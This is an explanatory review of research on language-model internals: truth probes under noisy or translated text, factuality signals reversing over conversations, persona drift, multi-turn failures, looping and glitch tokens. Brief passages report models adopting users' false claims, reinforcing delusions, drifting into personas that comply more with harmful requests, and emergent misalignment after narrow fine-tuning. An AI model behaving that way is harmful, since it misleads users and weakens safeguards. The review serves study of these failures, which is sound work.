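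That second analysis compares all the MMLU questions with those that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. The AUC was higher for the correctly answered questions, but it fell at least as steeply, with a slope of −0.67 for both the non-linear probe and P(True), compared with −0.53 and −0.59 respectively for the full set. A correct benchmark answer therefore does not guarantee a robust signal. However, the model answered the questions in their original wording, so the comparison does not show whether it would still have answered correctly after the text changed.

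### Larger models and longer questions

On True-False, the non-linear probe's slope was about the same for the Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters (−0.45 and −0.43) but much steeper for the one with 70 billion (−1.53). Haller and colleagues suggest that scale may make the representations less robust. However, the slope for P(True) became shallower, from −0.71 for the smallest model to −0.37 for the largest. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also found that more capable models represent truth more consistently when statements are negated.

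The steep slope may partly result from how it is calculated, which is the fall in AUC divided by the rise in perplexity. If typos raise perplexity less in a larger model, the same fall in AUC gives a steeper slope.

A flat slope can be misleading too. Haller and colleagues left Llama-3.2-1B out of their comparison of model sizes because its AUC started at 0.59 and had little room to fall. They describe Gemma-3-4B as the most robust model, with a slope of −0.07. But its linear probe had a slope of 0.00, with a standard error of 0.00, on all four datasets. A probe that had learned nothing and always had an AUC of 0.5 would give the same result.

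Separability also varied by subject. Among the 57 MMLU subjects, sociology started at an AUC of 0.80 with a slope of −0.57, while world history started at 0.83 with a slope of −2.04. Haller and colleagues were surprised that subjects with low perplexity, which are presumably well represented in the training data, were often less robust. They conclude that more training text may do little to improve robustness.

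Question length is a simpler explanation for part of this. The five subjects with the steepest slopes (professional medicine, professional law and three kinds of history) also have the longest questions. Long passages give a model more context for predicting each token, which lowers perplexity, and a few typos change the average perplexity of a long passage very little. Both effects make the slope steeper.

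### How much of the signal is really lost?

A random edit can remove the information needed to judge a statement, for example by turning 1945 into 1946. Separability should then fall in any model, however robust its knowledge. Haller and colleagues do not report how well people could judge the altered statements. They acknowledge that real users are unlikely to scatter punctuation through their text, and that natural paraphrases would be a better test but are hard to produce automatically.

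The probes may also have missed some of the signal. For each model and dataset, Haller and colleagues chose the layer that worked best on the original text and used it for every altered version. Poulis and colleagues found that the best layer varies from task to task, so typos or unusual word order might also move the signal to a different layer.

Perplexity is also a problem because it reflects more than how familiar a text is. Word frequency and phrasing affect it, and it partly reflects truth. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) used perplexity alone to separate true statements from false ones, with an AUC of 0.72 in English and 0.56 to 0.67 in seven other languages. In Haller and colleagues' results, translation lowered the AUC without measurably raising perplexity, so perplexity does not capture every change that affects the AUC.

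Even so, the AUC fell as perplexity rose for most of the models, and P(True), which requires no trained probe or choice of layer, usually fell too. The experiment is good evidence that noisy text makes truth harder to read from these models, but much weaker evidence that their knowledge depends on superficial resemblance to the training data. For example, negation reverses the truth of every statement, yet it did not lower the AUC of the newly trained probes. The experiment also used only open models released by early 2025, so the results may not hold for the larger closed models that most people now use.

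### From one language to another

*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tested whether a hallucination detector transfers between English and Arabic in six models. Each model answered the same 772 TruthfulQA questions in both languages, and GPT-4o judged which answers were hallucinations. The detector, a small neural network, used token probabilities and measures of how much the hidden states and attention changed between layers. The table gives its AUCs.

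| Model | Arabic, trained on Arabic | Arabic, trained on English | English, trained on English | English, trained on Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allam-7B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Silma-9B | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

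Changing the language barely affected the detector for Phi-4-mini, but it made the one for Silma perform worse than chance. Silma and Allam are both built mainly for Arabic, and Alansari and colleagues suggest that models trained on a more balanced mix of languages represent those languages more similarly. How well a detector transfers can also depend on which language it was trained on. For Aya, a detector trained on English worked nearly as well on Arabic as one trained on Arabic, but a detector trained on Arabic worked much worse on English than one trained on English.

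These figures may somewhat overstate how well the detector would work in practice, because the researchers rescaled the measurements separately for each language using the test answers. Someone applying the detector to a new language would need a batch of answers before judging any of them.

Alansari and colleagues also tested a change of subject within Arabic, using a second question set, HalluScore. For all six models, detectors trained on HalluScore did worse on the Arabic TruthfulQA questions than detectors trained on those questions. But for four of the six models, detectors trained on TruthfulQA had a higher AUC on HalluScore than detectors trained on HalluScore itself. For Phi-4-mini, the AUC was 0.72 with TruthfulQA training and 0.57 with HalluScore training. They attribute this to noisier examples in HalluScore. The detectors also had very few correct answers to learn from. Phi-4-mini's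 F1 score implies that only about 9 of its 206 test answers were correct, so its AUCs on HalluScore are very uncertain.

Detection also gets harder in languages with less training text. *MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) translated English questions and ready-made answers into three languages and applied an elaborate detector to the internal states of Mistral-7B. On HaluEval, the detector's AUC was 0.98 in English, 0.96 in French, 0.89 in Bangla and 0.79 in Amharic. The high English score is weak evidence of a truth signal, because the wording of HaluEval's answers can reveal which are false. The paper also does not make clear whether the detector was trained only on English, so the results could reflect either how well an English-trained detector works in other languages or how well true and false answers can be separated within each language.

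Ahmad and colleagues measured separability across languages more directly. They gave eight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the same 1,500 claims in eight languages and asked for a verdict of true or false. They also trained new linear probes for each language. Outside English, the probes averaged an AUC of 0.910, compared with 0.823 for the models' own verdicts. For Llama-3B in Arabic, the verdicts had an AUC of 0.523, barely better than guessing, while the probe reached 0.871.

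On average, the models' verdicts had an AUC 0.046 higher in English than in the other languages. Ahmad and colleagues attribute 0.026 of this gap to non-English hidden states containing less information about truth, and 0.021 to the readout using less of the information they do contain. To test the second explanation, they shifted and rotated the non-English hidden states at up to three layers to align them with the English ones. This closed 75% of the gap on average and raised the AUC of Llama-3B's Arabic verdicts from 0.523 to 0.841. A rotation cannot add information about a claim, so most of the missing signal must already have been present in a different direction, as in the two-entry example.

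This is important counterevidence to Haller and colleagues' finding that translation damages the signal. One likely reason the results differ is the prompt. Haller and colleagues probed the end of a bare statement, while Ahmad and colleagues asked the model for a verdict and probed the position where it would appear. Poulis and colleagues found that asking a model whether a statement is correct substantially changes the truth direction and helps probes trained on arithmetic work on facts.

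### The fractured representation hypothesis

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose more generally, in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, that ordinary training leaves a network's knowledge badly organised, in a "fractured entangled representation". The network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, each used in different contexts (fractured), and these mechanisms also affect unrelated things (entangled). For example, changing the hair colour in an image also changes the foliage behind it. Their main evidence comes from small networks that each produce a single image, such as a skull. Networks evolved through an open-ended search had fairly orderly internal parts, while networks trained in the usual way to draw the same images were disorganised inside. If language models store facts in this fractured way, a truth signal could easily work for one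 wording and fail for another. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that the problem extends to large models, but failed transfer can also happen because a probe learns the quirks of its training data. Ahmad and colleagues' rotation is some evidence against an extreme version of the hypothesis, because such a simple alignment between two languages would probably fail if a model stored the same facts in unrelated ways in each.

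## Do internal signals of truth change during a conversation?

Internal signals of truth can change during a conversation, sometimes within a few turns. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, a signal of factuality reversed for questions about the topic under discussion but mostly held for general facts. The best explanation so far is that the model had taken on a role, though the probe used to read the signal may also have measured something other than truth. Models also do worse when a user reveals a task over several messages, but that seems to happen more because they answer too early than because their signal of truth changes.

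### A direction for factuality

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote yes/no questions about general facts, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They gave Gemma each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the hidden state at the answer token. They then trained a linear probe on these hidden states to separate correct answers from wrong ones. Supplying both answers let them see how Gemma represents answers it would not have given.

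The probe's weights define a direction in the hidden states, which they call factuality. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer *a* to question *q*, the margin score for a set of questions is

margin = Σ [φ(q, correct answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)]

Suppose the probe gives the correct answer to a question a score of 2 and the wrong answer a score of −1 at the start of a chat. The margin is 2 − (−1) = 3. If the correct answer later scores −1 and the wrong one 1, the margin is −1 − 1 = −2, so the probe now ranks the wrong answer as more factual. If both scores shift by the same amount, the margin doesn't change.

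The first test was a short prompt in which the user declares "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two reversed answers follow, including that the Earth is larger than the sun. After these three turns, the margin was negative even for general facts that were not in the probe's training data. A direction for ethics, fitted the same way, also reversed.

This may only mean that the probe had learned which answer the model is expected to give. Post-training rewards factual answers, so the expected answer and the true one are normally the same. To separate them, Lampinen and colleagues refitted the direction on a mix of ordinary questions and opposite-day versions, so that it had to pick out the true answer even when the prompt called for a false one. They used this new direction in the experiments on longer conversations.

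### Conversations that reverse the signal

The researchers replayed two existing conversations to Gemma as if it had written the replies. One was a published exchange about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god.

In both cases, the margin became negative for questions about the topic while staying roughly the same for general facts. Gemma's answers changed in a similar way. The table shows the percentage of questions it answered correctly, with opposite day for comparison.

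| Questions about | No earlier conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The chakras conversation is the clearer test, because people disagree about how a model should answer when asked whether it has experiences. It also lowered accuracy on questions such as "Are you a large language model?", which is unsurprising given that the model had called itself a god.

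The results for general facts are stable partly because the researchers chose a layer where the probe worked on general questions, including within these same conversations. But the difference between general and topic questions appeared in most layers from about a third of the way through the model, and Gemma's accuracy on general facts barely fell.

This kind of change is worse for a hallucination detector than a weak signal. After the chakras conversation, Gemma gave wrong answers and the probe tended to rate them as factual, so it would not have flagged them.

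The signal reversed in much the same way when Gemma wrote its own replies to the user's side of the consciousness conversation. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the signal swung back and forth with each change of speaker.

Stories had a much weaker effect than the conversations. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the margin, and one about a language model becoming conscious changed it somewhat more. Adding one exchange in which the model criticises its earlier replies partly undid the chakras effect, moving the margin back towards the correct answers.

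Gemma's 12B version showed similar but weaker changes, and the 4B version showed little change. The opposite-day result also appeared in Qwen3 14B, but that model answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly before any conversation, so it had no reliable signal to reverse on those questions.

A final experiment tested whether steering works the same way throughout a conversation. A direction found at the token just before the answer pushes Gemma towards "Yes". After the chakras conversation, the same push made "No" more likely, but its effect was similar before and after the consciousness conversation. This direction comes from a different token than the factuality direction, so the experiment does not show that the factuality signal controls the answers.

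### A role, a changed representation or a faulty probe?

A negative margin has at least three possible explanations, which make different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The model adopts a role | The signal switches as soon as the role does, and changes little after an obvious story |
| The model's representation of truth changes | The change outlasts the role, and even a better probe cannot recover the original signal |
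| The probe never measured truth | A better probe keeps working in the same conversation |

Lampinen and colleagues favour the role explanation over a fundamental change in what the model knows. The argument, the correction and the stories all support it. But a probe that tracked what the current speaker is likely to say would have produced the same results, so these experiments can't rule out a faulty probe. Both explanations could be right if the model adopts a role and the probe tracks that role instead of the truth.

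Better probes can recover the truth under at least some roles. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) told three models, including Gemma 3 27B, to play 15 characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They then put true and false answers after the same role instruction and tested whether probes could tell them apart. But on Llama 3.3 70B, a probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" had an AUC of 0.33, so it usually ranked the false answer as more truthful.

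Many of the probes seemed to track whether an answer followed instructions rather than whether it was true. In one test, the model had to answer "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets. The two possible answers were "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is false but follows it. All but one of the earlier probes did worse than chance on such pairs.

To remove this confusion, von Klinski and colleagues added examples in which the instructions require the wrong answer, but labelled every answer by whether it was true. The resulting probe had an AUC of 0.976 on Llama and at least 0.9 on all three models. The models therefore still represented the ordinary truth while playing a character who denies it.

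This is good evidence against the idea that adopting a role erases the truth signal. It does not settle what happened in the chakras conversation, because the opposite-day examples in Lampinen and colleagues' training data served much the same purpose and the direction they found still reversed. Unlike Lampinen and colleagues, von Klinski and colleagues used one instruction instead of a long exchange, trained their probe on more varied statements, and read the token that ends the reply. Running their probe on the chakras conversation would be an informative test.

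*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) also found that instructions to play a role change a model's statements much more than its truth signal. The characters were historical figures such as Darwin, who would accept that light travels through an invisible "aether". On a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to speak as such characters raised the truth signal for their false beliefs by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended those beliefs only 14% of the time.

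Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, had a larger effect. It can make the model behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In a Llama model trained this way, false statements that denied or praised historical atrocities moved up by 0.28. The model defended false statements 56% of the time across a wider set of topics. A model's representation of truth can change, but in this example the change required altering the model's weights, which an ordinary conversation does not do.

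Results on ordinary trivia also give some support to the faulty-probe explanation. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers and applied it unchanged after the user's next message. The probe's score rose both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the correct one, so the probe seemed to track which answer the model settled on, not whether it was true. However, the pattern did not hold on new questions in four other models.

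Tran also had Qwen rate whether its own answers were true. When Qwen switched from a correct answer to a wrong one proposed by the user, the probability it assigned to its current answer being true fell by about 0.85 on average. Qwen could evidently adopt a user's claim while still rating it as false. In such cases the failure is closer to compliance than to a change in how Qwen represents truth.

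### Drift away from the assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured the model's role directly in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and averaged the hidden states for each role. They then subtracted the average across roles from the average for the model's normal replies. The result is a direction called the Assistant Axis, and a reply's position along it indicates how close the reply is to the model's usual persona.

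The researchers had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near their usual persona when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI.

The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, so the conversation's length alone does not explain the drift. This fits the quick reversals in Lampinen and colleagues' scripted argument, although the latest message also depends on the conversation before it.

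Drift also made bad behaviour more likely. When Lu and colleagues gave a model a role in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second, the model's distance from its usual persona had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with how often it complied. To limit drift, they used a method called activation capping, which changes the hidden state *h* only if it falls too low on the axis *v*:

h_new = h + v · max(τ − h·v, 0)

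If the threshold τ is 5 and the state's position on the axis is 3, capping adds 2 units toward the usual persona. If the position is 6, it adds nothing. Applied to several layers, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts designed to change the persona, without lowering performance on four general tests.

These results concern harmful and strange replies more than factual errors, although the two can overlap. In some of the case studies, for example, a model reinforced a user's delusions. But Lu and colleagues did not test whether a truth signal reverses as a model drifts, so the connection to Lampinen and colleagues' results is plausible but not established.

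Coding may be more prone to drift than the short conversations suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports persona drift across 23 models from 10 organisations in coding sessions where AI agents take thousands of steps. Compressing the earlier conversation did not reliably reset the persona, but a single reminder of the intended role largely restored the model's usual style.

### When a task arrives in pieces

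Conversation can also make a model less reliable when no unusual role is involved. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user asks how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. The correct answer is five hours, but a model that answers before the user mentions melting would get three.

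Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including code, mathematics and summaries, with ten runs per instruction. When an instruction was split across several messages, scores were on average 39% lower than when the model received it all at once. Putting all the pieces into a single message preserved about 95% of the original performance, so the rewording does not explain the drop. Scores fell even though, as the researchers note in the 2026 version of the paper, the split format let a model make several attempts and receive credit for the best one.

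To separate ability from consistency, they calculated two measures for each instruction:

- Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the scores across runs.
- Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th.

Aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. They conclude that models mostly lose reliability, not ability.

The measures exaggerate this contrast. Four of the six tasks score each answer as either 100 (right) or 0 (wrong), so a large drop in the success rate can count entirely as lost reliability. If a model goes from ten correct runs out of ten to two, its aptitude stays the same because the 90th percentile is still 100, but its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. The drop in average score does not depend on these measures.

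Randomness in token sampling explains only part of the inconsistency. When this randomness was minimized, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 with complete instructions. When the instructions arrived in pieces, its unreliability stayed at around 30, even with the simulated user's randomness also minimized, so tiny differences early in a conversation can evidently grow.

Laban and colleagues found that models often fill in missing details with assumptions, answer too early and then rely on their own wrong attempts. Incorrect references on HalluHard similarly reappeared in later answers. Restating everything in a final message raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, but the model scored 93.0 when it received the full instruction at the start. It had all the information in both cases, so the earlier exchange must have lowered its score.

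*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes more of the problem to incomplete requests. Rewriting the scattered messages as one explicit instruction substantially improved performance and consistency, which suggests that long conversations are not inherently unreliable. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.1-8B to wait for missing details also helped, raising its accuracy on instructions split across messages from 44.7% to 71.7%.

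Newer models still have the problem, but less severely. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team found that the average loss fell from 39% to 33%, with some models losing only 10–20% on Python tasks. Li, Fu and colleagues measured losses of 13.7 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5, compared with 19.3 for the older GPT-4o, in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026).

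They also tested how much of the loss came from the models' own earlier replies. They replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Across five models, the average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7, a small part of the loss. Scores rose 22 points on calls to outside software but fell 13 points on writing code, where earlier drafts were presumably useful.

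Researchers looked in Qwen3-14B's hidden states for signs that an earlier reply had harmed the final answer. Replacing a single reply changed later hidden states slightly more when the replacement improved the final answer than when it made no difference. But none of their internal measures, which included attention to the earlier reply, consistently identified the harmful replies across the three tasks.

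## Why does generated text sometimes collapse into loops or nonsense?

A loop usually starts when a model gives too little probability to the step that would move the text forward, and it continues because each repetition makes the next one more likely. Other breakdowns start with the input, such as a word repeated hundreds of times or a token that rarely appeared in the training data. The generated text can still be true, as when a model keeps repeating a correct statement about a maths problem without solving it.

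### How a loop feeds itself

Holtzman and colleagues (2020) showed that language models write generic, repetitive text when the decoding method favours likely tokens too strongly. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, credit them with drawing wide attention to the problem.

A model's own output becomes part of the text it continues. Suppose a model has just finished a sentence and is equally likely to repeat it or write something new, and that each repetition raises the logit for repeating by 1 relative to the alternative.

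| Repetitions so far | Logit lead for repeating | Chance of another repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 3 | 95% |
| 4 | 4 | 98% |

About 30% of runs would never leave this loop. If the chance of repeating stayed at 50%, only one run in a thousand would reach ten repetitions. Pipis and colleagues saw a similar build-up in real models. The models' probabilities looked fairly normal at the start of a loop, then became increasingly concentrated on the repeated text.

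Attention heads that copy earlier patterns probably contribute to loops. An induction head finds earlier places where the current token occurred and raises the logit of the token that followed it there. This helps the model complete a name that appeared a page ago. But if the model has written "the word is the pair sorted" ten times and then writes "pair" again, the head finds ten earlier matches, all followed by "sorted", and raises the logit of "sorted" again.

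Training data may also contribute to looping, since some web text repeats the same words many times. Pipis and colleagues tested this on a small model trained to find paths through a graph. When one training example in a thousand was a pure loop, the model's probability of continuing a loop rose towards 1 as the loop went on. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant.

The strength of the effect depends on temperature, the number each logit is divided by before softmax. A temperature of 2 would halve the leads in the table, and only about 13% of runs would never escape the loop. A temperature of 0 means greedy decoding, so the model would repeat itself forever once repeating had any lead.

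### Why reasoning models start looping

Looping became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, but it returned with reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Pipis and colleagues tested open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each temperature, with a limit of 30,000 tokens per response. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-gram (a run of 30 consecutive items of text) appeared in it at least 20 times.

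Every reasoning model tested looped under greedy decoding. Among versions of Qwen trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the smallest looped in 76% of responses and the largest in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, the larger model whose reasoning it had learned to imitate. Looping was more common on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest.

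In one problem, the letters A to L form six two-letter words, each with its letters in alphabetical order, and the model must find the probability that the last word contains G. OpenThinker3-1.5B counted the possible pairings correctly. It then kept rederiving that each word is a sorted pair, and finally repeated one statement of this fact endlessly. Pipis and colleagues gave QwQ-32B the text from just before the final loop, and it continued under greedy decoding without getting stuck. The smaller model's probabilities therefore caused the loop, which the text alone did not make inevitable.

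They explain such loops by a difference in how hard two steps are to learn. Suppose that in the training text the correct next step follows 70% of the time and a return to an earlier point follows 30% of the time. The return is easy to learn because it looks much the same in every problem. If the model cannot tell the correct step from four others that would be correct in other problems, it splits the 70% among all five, giving each 14%. Greedy decoding then chooses the return, at 30%. In general, with probability *p* for the easy step and *n* indistinguishable hard ones, greedy decoding goes back whenever

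p > (1 − p)/n

The graph task tested this with a starting point that led to a junction with five paths, only one of which reached the goal. The training examples moved towards the goal 70% of the time and jumped back to the start 30% of the time. Under greedy decoding, the trained model often looped between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from picking a path at random. When the paths were shorter, the correct one was easier to learn and the loops almost disappeared.

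A second cause is a tendency to repeat the same mistake. In another version of the task, the training examples followed random paths and went back only from dead ends, so there was no hard step to learn. The model still gave slightly higher probability to some paths, and to the same ones each time it returned to the junction. Greedy decoding therefore kept sending it down the same dead ends. It solved 44% of the problems this way, compared with about 99% when it sampled at the positive temperatures tested.

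The model's second-ranked path stayed the same between 60% of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never takes that path. This suggests that the model does not favour a path simply because it has just taken it. When Pipis and colleagues changed the training examples to favour untried paths slightly, the loops stopped and accuracy reached 100%. OpenThinker3-1.5B showed similar behaviour on a real problem about divisibility by 22, where it made an error, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same error several times.

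The graph task is much simpler than real reasoning, and Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that several causes probably act together in real models. Still, both of their explanations involve badly learned probabilities, and neither requires the model's layers to be inconsistent with each other.

Raising the temperature reduces looping but doesn't correct those probabilities. In a version of the graph task whose training examples included some wrong turns, the model's responses averaged 67.4 tokens at a temperature of 1, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. At very high temperatures, the model occasionally wrote connections that did not exist in the graph, so setting the temperature too high can replace loops with nonsense.

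Looping also depends on the type of training. The chat versions of Phi-4 and one small Qwen model barely looped, while the corresponding reasoning models looped heavily. Reasoning text contains a lot of backtracking and restating, so there are more places for a loop to start. The chat models had lower limits on output length and so fewer chances to loop, which makes the comparison not quite fair, though Pipis and colleagues partly allowed for this by requiring only 10 repetitions to count as a loop. Additional reinforcement learning had little effect on Phi-4's loop rate.

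These loop rates are much higher than most users would see, because most providers recommend a temperature high enough to prevent loops and because the problems were hard for models of this size. The tests were run in 2025 on open models only, so the rates should not be applied to the leading models of late 2026.

### When the prompt repeats one word

A model can also have the opposite problem and fail to repeat a word when it should. When Yona, Shumailov and colleagues gave Pythia-12B the word "as" 50 times, it began to explain 3D printing (*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, 2025). After a long run of "poem", LLaMA-1 wrote about the United States in the 19th century, then kept repeating sentences about "great social change".

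They trace this drift to the special role of the first token. At each position, a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head that finds nothing relevant still has to put its weight somewhere. In many models most of it goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. In LLaMA-2-7B, the sink forms in three steps:

1. Heads in the first attention layer mostly attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has nothing before it and can attend only to itself, which gives it a distinctive hidden state.
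2. A neuron in an early feed-forward block responds to this state by adding very large values to it.
3. The enlarged state attracts attention in later layers.

Repeating one word many times disrupts the first step. If a prompt contains five ordinary tokens followed by 45 copies of "poem", and an attention head weights all the tokens equally, the copies supply 90% of the head's output. With 495 copies they supply 99%, and the output is almost the same as if "poem" stood alone at the start of a text. The neuron therefore enlarges the hidden states of the late copies as well, and these draw the attention that normally goes to the first token.

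The number of copies needed ranged from about 450 in LLaMA-1-7B to 4,000 in LLaMA-3-8B. When Yona and colleagues switched off the neurons responsible, the enlarged states shrank for both the first token and the repeated ones. They also tried a gentler edit, holding one neuron at its ordinary level for every token after the first. This prevented the drift in their published examples and changed scores on five general tests by less than two points.

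This is good but incomplete evidence that the neurons matter. Yona and colleagues do not report how often the edit works, and some words, including "dust", never produced extra sinks in LLaMA-2. They identified the neurons in four models, but Pythia was not one of them, and it drifted after only 50 copies, so the 3D printing example may have a different cause. The experiments also do not show that the same thing happens when a model loops on a whole sentence, which repeats a mixture of tokens.

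Repetition in a prompt can also affect how well a model retrieves information, depending on where in the text the retrieval happens. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) studies this effect and notes that it resembles attention sinks, but does not claim that the mechanism is the same.

### Tokens the model has hardly seen

A single rare token can make a model produce nonsense. Developers usually build a model's vocabulary separately, from a smaller dataset than the training data, so it can contain tokens that rarely or never appear in training. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) calls these "under-trained" tokens, also known as glitch tokens, and warns that they can lead to hallucination or garbled output.

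The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that had its own token in some OpenAI models. In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that a model asked to repeat this string wrote "distribute" instead. Training teaches a model what a token means mainly by adjusting the list of numbers that represents the token whenever it occurs. If the token never occurs, those numbers stay close to arbitrary, and every later layer builds on them. Shuffled text is a different problem, because its tokens are familiar and only their order is strange.

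Under-trained tokens tend to be represented by similar lists of numbers, which makes them easier to find. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a tool that searches for clusters of such tokens and then tests the candidates. Across eight models with at most 13 billion parameters, up to 99.4% of the tokens it flagged were real glitch tokens, and it found 63.2% of all glitch tokens on average.

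### The emoji that does not exist

There is no seahorse emoji, and a formal proposal for one failed in 2018. In 2025, users noticed that asking ChatGPT for one could produce a long series of wrong symbols. In one reply, GPT-5 offered a unicorn, a dragon, a shrimp, a horse and a jellyfish, and corrected itself after nearly every attempt.

The episode starts with an ordinary factual error, in which the models treat the seahorse emoji as real. duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes Theia Vogel, who investigated the case and suggests two possible reasons. Many people wrongly remember such an emoji, and their claims may be in the training data, or the models may generalise from the many other sea animals that do have one.

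Vogel also inspected the layers with the logit lens. According to Spicker's *The Model Has No Seahorse* (2026), the late layers built a state that combined "seahorse" with "emoji". For an emoji that exists, such a state would resemble the stored vector of the right token. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes Brian Huang's explanation that the model fails here because the state reaches the readout and there is no seahorse emoji for it to match.

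In a toy readout, suppose the three entries of a hidden state stand for "horse", "sea" and "emoji", and the final state is (1, 1, 2).

| Token | Stored vector | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical fish emoji | (0, 1.2, 1) | 3.2 | 47% |
| Horse emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 3.0 | 39% |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 2.0 | 14% |

A seahorse emoji with the vector (1, 1, 1) would have had a logit of 4 and ranked first. Because no such emoji exists, the fish emoji ranks first instead. Softmax always divides 100% of the probability among the tokens that exist, so the output gives no direct sign that the best match was poor. In real models the mismatch can also spread over several steps, since one emoji may take more than one token.

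Once the fish is in the text, a correction such as "no, that's a fish" becomes a likely continuation. But the request and the false assumption that the emoji exists remain, so the model builds much the same internal state again and picks another symbol. Spicker describes how the growing list of failures pushes the model away from its earlier answers until it falls into a cycle or gives up.

The logit lens requires access to a model's weights. Of the models that Spicker says Vogel examined (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini Pro and Llama 3), only Llama 3 has public weights, so the layer evidence can come only from Llama 3, and the evidence for the others comes from their replies. Even in Llama 3, finding a combination of "seahorse" and "emoji" does not prove that it causes the wrong symbols. A direct test would be to weaken the "emoji" part of the state and check whether the model then writes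 something else.

Spicker argues that this is not an ordinary hallucination, because the model's knowledge is correct and only its vocabulary is inadequate. That seems wrong, since a model that had learned that the emoji does not exist could say so in ordinary words, using tokens it already has. Futurism's *In Its Confusion* instead links the behaviour to the tendency of OpenAI's models to please users. This tendency may prolong a model's attempts, but the readout explanation doesn't depend on it.

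This breakdown comes closest to internal inconsistency of those described here, because the model's final state represents something that the output cannot express. The false belief that triggers it can arise without this conflict.

### Reasoning that people cannot read

Some reasoning models write reasoning that is hard to follow but still leads to a correct answer. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of readable reasoning, and the model switched between languages partway through its reasoning. Its rewards depended mainly on the final answer, so training did little to keep the text readable.

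DeepSeek later added a reward for the share of words in the intended language when it trained R1. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance, so mixed-language reasoning doesn't necessarily mean the computation has failed. In a loop, by contrast, the model usually stops making progress.

### How to measure a breakdown

The simplest measure of repetition is the share of word sequences that have already appeared in the text:

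repeated share = 1 − (number of different sequences / total number of sequences)

"The cat sat the cat sat the cat sat" contains seven three-word sequences, but only three different ones. The repeated share is therefore 1 − 3/7, or 57%. This measure can be calculated without a judge, but it also counts harmless repetition, such as a chorus or the fixed wording of a contract.

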